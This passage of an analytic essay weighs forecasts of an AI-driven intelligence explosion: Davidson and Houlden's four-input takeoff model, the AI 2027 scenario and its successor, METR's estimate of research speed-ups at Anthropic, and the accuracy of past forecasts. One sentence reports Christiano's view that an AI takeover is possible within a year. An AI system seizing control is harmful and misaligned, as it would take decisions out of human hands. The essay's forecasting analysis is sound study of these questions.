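| Fourth | 7.5 points | 14.5 points | 33 points |

The unreleased models already make the first course unlikely. The other two are hard to tell apart in the first year because they differ by only about 2.5 points in each half-year, and versions of what dprkay takes to be the same underlying model differ by more than 1.5 points. In the third half-year, which ends in April 2027, the difference between the two courses grows to almost ten points.

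Progress would stay faster only if AI kept contributing more and more. Cotra points out that improvements get harder to find, so a fixed boost to human researchers speeds up progress at first, but the effect gradually fades. If the pace fell back while staff and compute kept growing as before, AI's contribution would no longer be growing fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. If the pace kept rising even though hiring and compute growth had slowed, that would be much better evidence of a runaway process than the doubling so far.

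Anthropic's tests are also becoming too easy for its models. A model that already solves nearly everything has little room to score higher, so progress on the index could slow even if research has not. To check whether research has slowed, METR would need harder tasks, preferably including some without a clear specification, and older models' scores on the same tasks.

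## How these doubts change forecasts of rapid takeoff

It will take months to see whether Anthropic's pace keeps rising, so for now forecasters rely on models. They represent each doubt as a number in the model, then change that number to see whether the doubt would delay, shrink or prevent a takeoff.

### A model with four inputs

Davidson and Houlden, who estimated how far software is from its limits, also modelled what happens on the way there. Their model starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much research labour. The supply of chips then stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to understand it or check that it is safe. Four inputs determine the rest:

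- The initial speed-up is how much faster software progress becomes straight away. A shortage of compute for experiments lowers it. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research effort, *r*, determine whether progress then speeds up or slows down. They use 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The returns to parallel labour, *p*, describe how much a larger workforce helps. Brooks's law is a reason to expect a low value. At their median of 0.3, doubling the workforce makes progress only 1.23 times as fast.
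- The distance to the limits of software is 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace.

The first input depends mostly on opinion. In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the researchers interviewed named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so a huge supply of labour would not speed up progress enormously. Still, five researchers thought such a supply would make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average estimate of about 5. If software supplies half of all progress, software progress would have to be about 10 times as fast to reach that average. A simple equation gives 15 times, but Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements.

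Their value for *r* starts at 1.4, an estimate from computer vision. They double it because efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise it to 4 for improvements made after training. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because the scale of hardware is fixed, and to 1.2 because returns will probably get worse by 2030. Without the doubling, the same steps end at about 0.6. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how many less capable researchers it takes to match a more capable one.

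Each doubling of software takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before. When *p* is 1, this reduces to the simpler formula used to explain why the threshold for *r* is 1. A smaller *p* makes any acceleration or slowdown more gradual.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges:

| AI progress at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
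|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers. Allowing for the time it takes to train new models from scratch hardly changed the results, because the simulated company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training.

### Delay, shrink or prevent

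The next table starts with each input at its middle value and applies their equations to one change at a time. Software has recently doubled every three months and supplied half of all progress, so software alone must double 24 times to match three years of total progress.

| Change | Progress in the first year | Time to make three years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 years | 7 months |
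| Initial speed-up of 2 instead of 8 | 1.1 years | 29 months |
| *r* of 0.8 instead of 1.2 | 2.1 years | 27 months |
| *r* of 0.4 | 1 year | over 600 years |
| *p* of 0.15 instead of 0.3, same *r* | 4.3 years | 8 months |
| *p* of 0.15, which also lowers *r* to 0.6 | 2 years | 30 months |
| Limits 6 years away instead of 11 | 3.4 years | 9 months |

A small initial speed-up delays everything. Software goes through the same improvements, but each takes four times as long.

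A nearby limit makes the takeoff smaller. The first three years' worth of progress would take only two months longer, but five years' worth would take almost 19 years instead of 15 months. Someone watching the first few months could not easily tell whether a limit was nearby.

A low *r* can prevent a takeoff. At 0.4, progress nearly stops after a year of rapid work unless the company gets more chips. At 0.8, progress also slows from the start, but the initial speed-up still brings two years' worth of progress in the first year.

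The effect of coordination problems depends on whether *p* and *r* can vary independently. Davidson and Houlden vary them separately, so lowering *p* alone has little effect. But *r* equals *p* divided by a number for how quickly ideas get harder to find. If that number stays the same, halving *p* also halves *r*, and Brooks's law becomes a serious objection.

The model leaves out the strictest form of the compute bottleneck because it assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. In the middle case, software progress peaks at almost 11 times its recent pace. If fixed compute capped the pace at 5.7 times, as the estimate from American manufacturing implies, the first year could bring at most 2.9 years of progress. A cap of 32 times would not affect the middle case.

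### *AI 2027* and its successor

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the *AI 2027* scenario has coding agents speeding up AI research in 2027, AI passing human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence arriving by early 2028. Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20% chance of faster progress than this.

In the takeoff forecast behind the scenario, the forecasters accounted for the scarcity of experiments only in their estimates of how much AI would speed up each stage. They included research judgement as a milestone, reached when AI beats the best human researchers.

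In December 2025 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a replacement called the *AI Futures Model*. The new model treats compute for experiments as a separate input, so better coding helps less and less as experiments become scarce. Research judgement, which the group calls "research taste", determines how much a company learns from each experiment. The group expects it to be the main driver of any intelligence explosion that happens without more chips.

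Better judgement alone does not produce such an explosion in the new model when its inputs are set to middle values. Each doubling of AI's speed-up takes 20% longer than the last, whereas in *AI 2027* each took about 30% less time. If the first doubling takes three months, five doublings take about 22 months in the new model and about 8 in the *AI 2027* model. But the inputs are uncertain, and successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations.

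The revision also moved the arrival of a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031, again with middle values. The group traced the five years to specific changes:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mainly of how quickly AI takes on longer tasks | about 1 year |
| Diminishing returns, and less help from AI before it reaches this level | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
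| Compute for experiments | about 1 year |

The sceptics' objections account for much of the delay. The group had not noticed that its old model assumed software improvements do not get harder to find, so that an AI system that doubled the pace of research would do so forever. The group also found a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help in the meantime.

### Predicted and observed speed-ups

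These corrections made the model more realistic, but in 2026 AI research sped up more than the model had predicted. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using METR's assessment of Anthropic, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That put the speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model.

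If METR is right, Greenblatt's forecast of a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times was also too low. The result should have been less surprising by the autumn because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters responded by moving their predicted dates earlier. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace all human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028.

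They used several methods to date the automated researcher:

- Extending the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 gives February 2027.

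These methods are not independent, since nearly all the recent data come from Anthropic. The earliest date also becomes later if the simulations have to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because many of the simulations that reached 1.7 by November had been growing faster than that. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would overturn the main conclusion. They could not work out why their earlier model was wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about the corrected version.

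Others revised their forecasts less. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. The essay also reports that Paul Christiano, who once thought a sudden leap to superhuman AI very unlikely, now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months.

### Superintelligence within a year

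Cotra bases one of the shortest forecasts on METR's result. Anthropic's doubled pace may require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast and AI to multiply researchers' labour perhaps tenfold. If so, better models should speed researchers up further. If these gains compound, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less.

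The starting point is uncertain, because METR's estimate of the pace is rough and Anthropic removed METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration.

The tenfold figure also assumes that labour can make up for scarce compute fairly easily. The software developer O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, objects that engineers who write and debug code several times faster still need cluster time, power and clean data to test their ideas. The constant-elasticity formula shows how much this matters. A ρ of 0 is Cotra's assumption, and −0.4 is the figure from manufacturing:

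| Speed of algorithmic progress | Labour needed if ρ = 0 | Labour needed if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 5 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 22 times |
| 5 times | 25 times | about 1,700 times |
| 6 times | 36 times | no amount is enough |

If the bottleneck is severe, AI must already be helping researchers even more than Cotra thinks, but further help will soon achieve almost nothing. If algorithms are improving three times as fast, a bottleneck this severe would require a 22-fold uplift, well above the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff reported. That is some evidence against such a severe bottleneck, though it would be easily consistent with algorithms improving twice as fast.

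Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches a similar conclusion by examining each link in the feedback loop. More capable models seem to add much more research labour than he had thought. Extra labour seems to raise total research effort only slightly more than he had thought, because a doubled pace rules out the most extreme compute bottlenecks but not a cap at several times today's pace. Research effort also seems to produce a little more progress than he expected. He now considers an intelligence explosion more likely, but thinks it "could still go either way".

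The claim that the gains will compound is the least secure part of the argument. Lifland and colleagues' two figures for the pace of progress, 1.2 times in May and 1.7 times in November, can be extended in at least two ways. If the pace keeps growing by the same percentage, it reaches 3.4 times by November 2027, and that year yields about 2.5 years of progress. If the extra speed from AI, which rose from 0.2 to 0.7, keeps growing by the same percentage, the pace reaches 9.6 times by then, and the year yields about 4.1 years of progress.

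Davidson and Houlden estimate very roughly that an AI researcher far better than any human is six years of progress beyond full automation. Neither extension yields six years of progress by November 2027, even if full automation had already happened. Cotra's one-year extrapolation therefore requires acceleration to increase more sharply than these two figures suggest. Full automation might cause that increase, since people would no longer slow the remaining steps, but the engineers dispute this.

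### How past forecasts have fared

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

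In January 2026, the best model could complete five-hour software tasks about half the time. Cotra's middle forecast was that the best model would complete 24-hour tasks at the same rate by the end of the year. By early March, METR had measured a newer model at about 12 hours, though the measurement was very uncertain, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative.

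Bold predictions have often failed too. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had judged five well-known predictions. One came true, as AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But AI had not made radiologists obsolete, written 90% of code by 2025, become smarter than any human by the end of 2025 or joined the workforce that year as agents. The site picks the most publicized predictions, so these five are not a fair sample of optimists' forecasts. Some of the failed predictions were early rather than wrong. For example, Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's new code by September 2026.

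*AI 2027* falls between these extremes. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Yet the speed-up from AI, the measure that matters most for self-improvement, is now ahead of the scenario.

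Older forecasts don't show a consistent bias toward optimism. The AI Futures Project notes that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, and later moved the date to 2040. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, which now looks far more plausible than it did then. Cotra's 2020 forecast gave 2050 as the median date for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. Davidson's 2023 model put human-level AI at 2040, but updating it with recent data on compute and algorithms moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

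This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI will soon stop improving. It is much weaker evidence about a takeoff, because nobody has yet automated all of AI research, so forecasts of what happens afterwards are untested. A sceptic who was wrong about how soon AI would write most code could still be right that *r* is below 1.

### Fast progress without an explosion

Someone can doubt a runaway process and still expect rapid progress. In Davidson and Houlden's model, if full automation initially makes software progress 32 times as fast, the top of their range, three years of progress takes less than seven months even with an *r* of 0.8.

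More chips could also allow AI to keep improving substantially after the feedback has weakened. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. One reason for the additional 30%, which covers takeoffs lasting one to three years, is that AI might speed up the production of chips and the rest of the economy even if better research judgement cannot sustain an intelligence explosion.

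Even a steady pace of AI progress would leave little time for institutions that plan years ahead. Suppose a government needs four years to pass a law on advanced AI and set up a regulator. If AI improves at twice its old pace during those years, without accelerating further, then by the time the regulator opens, AI systems will be as advanced as the government had expected them to be after eight years.
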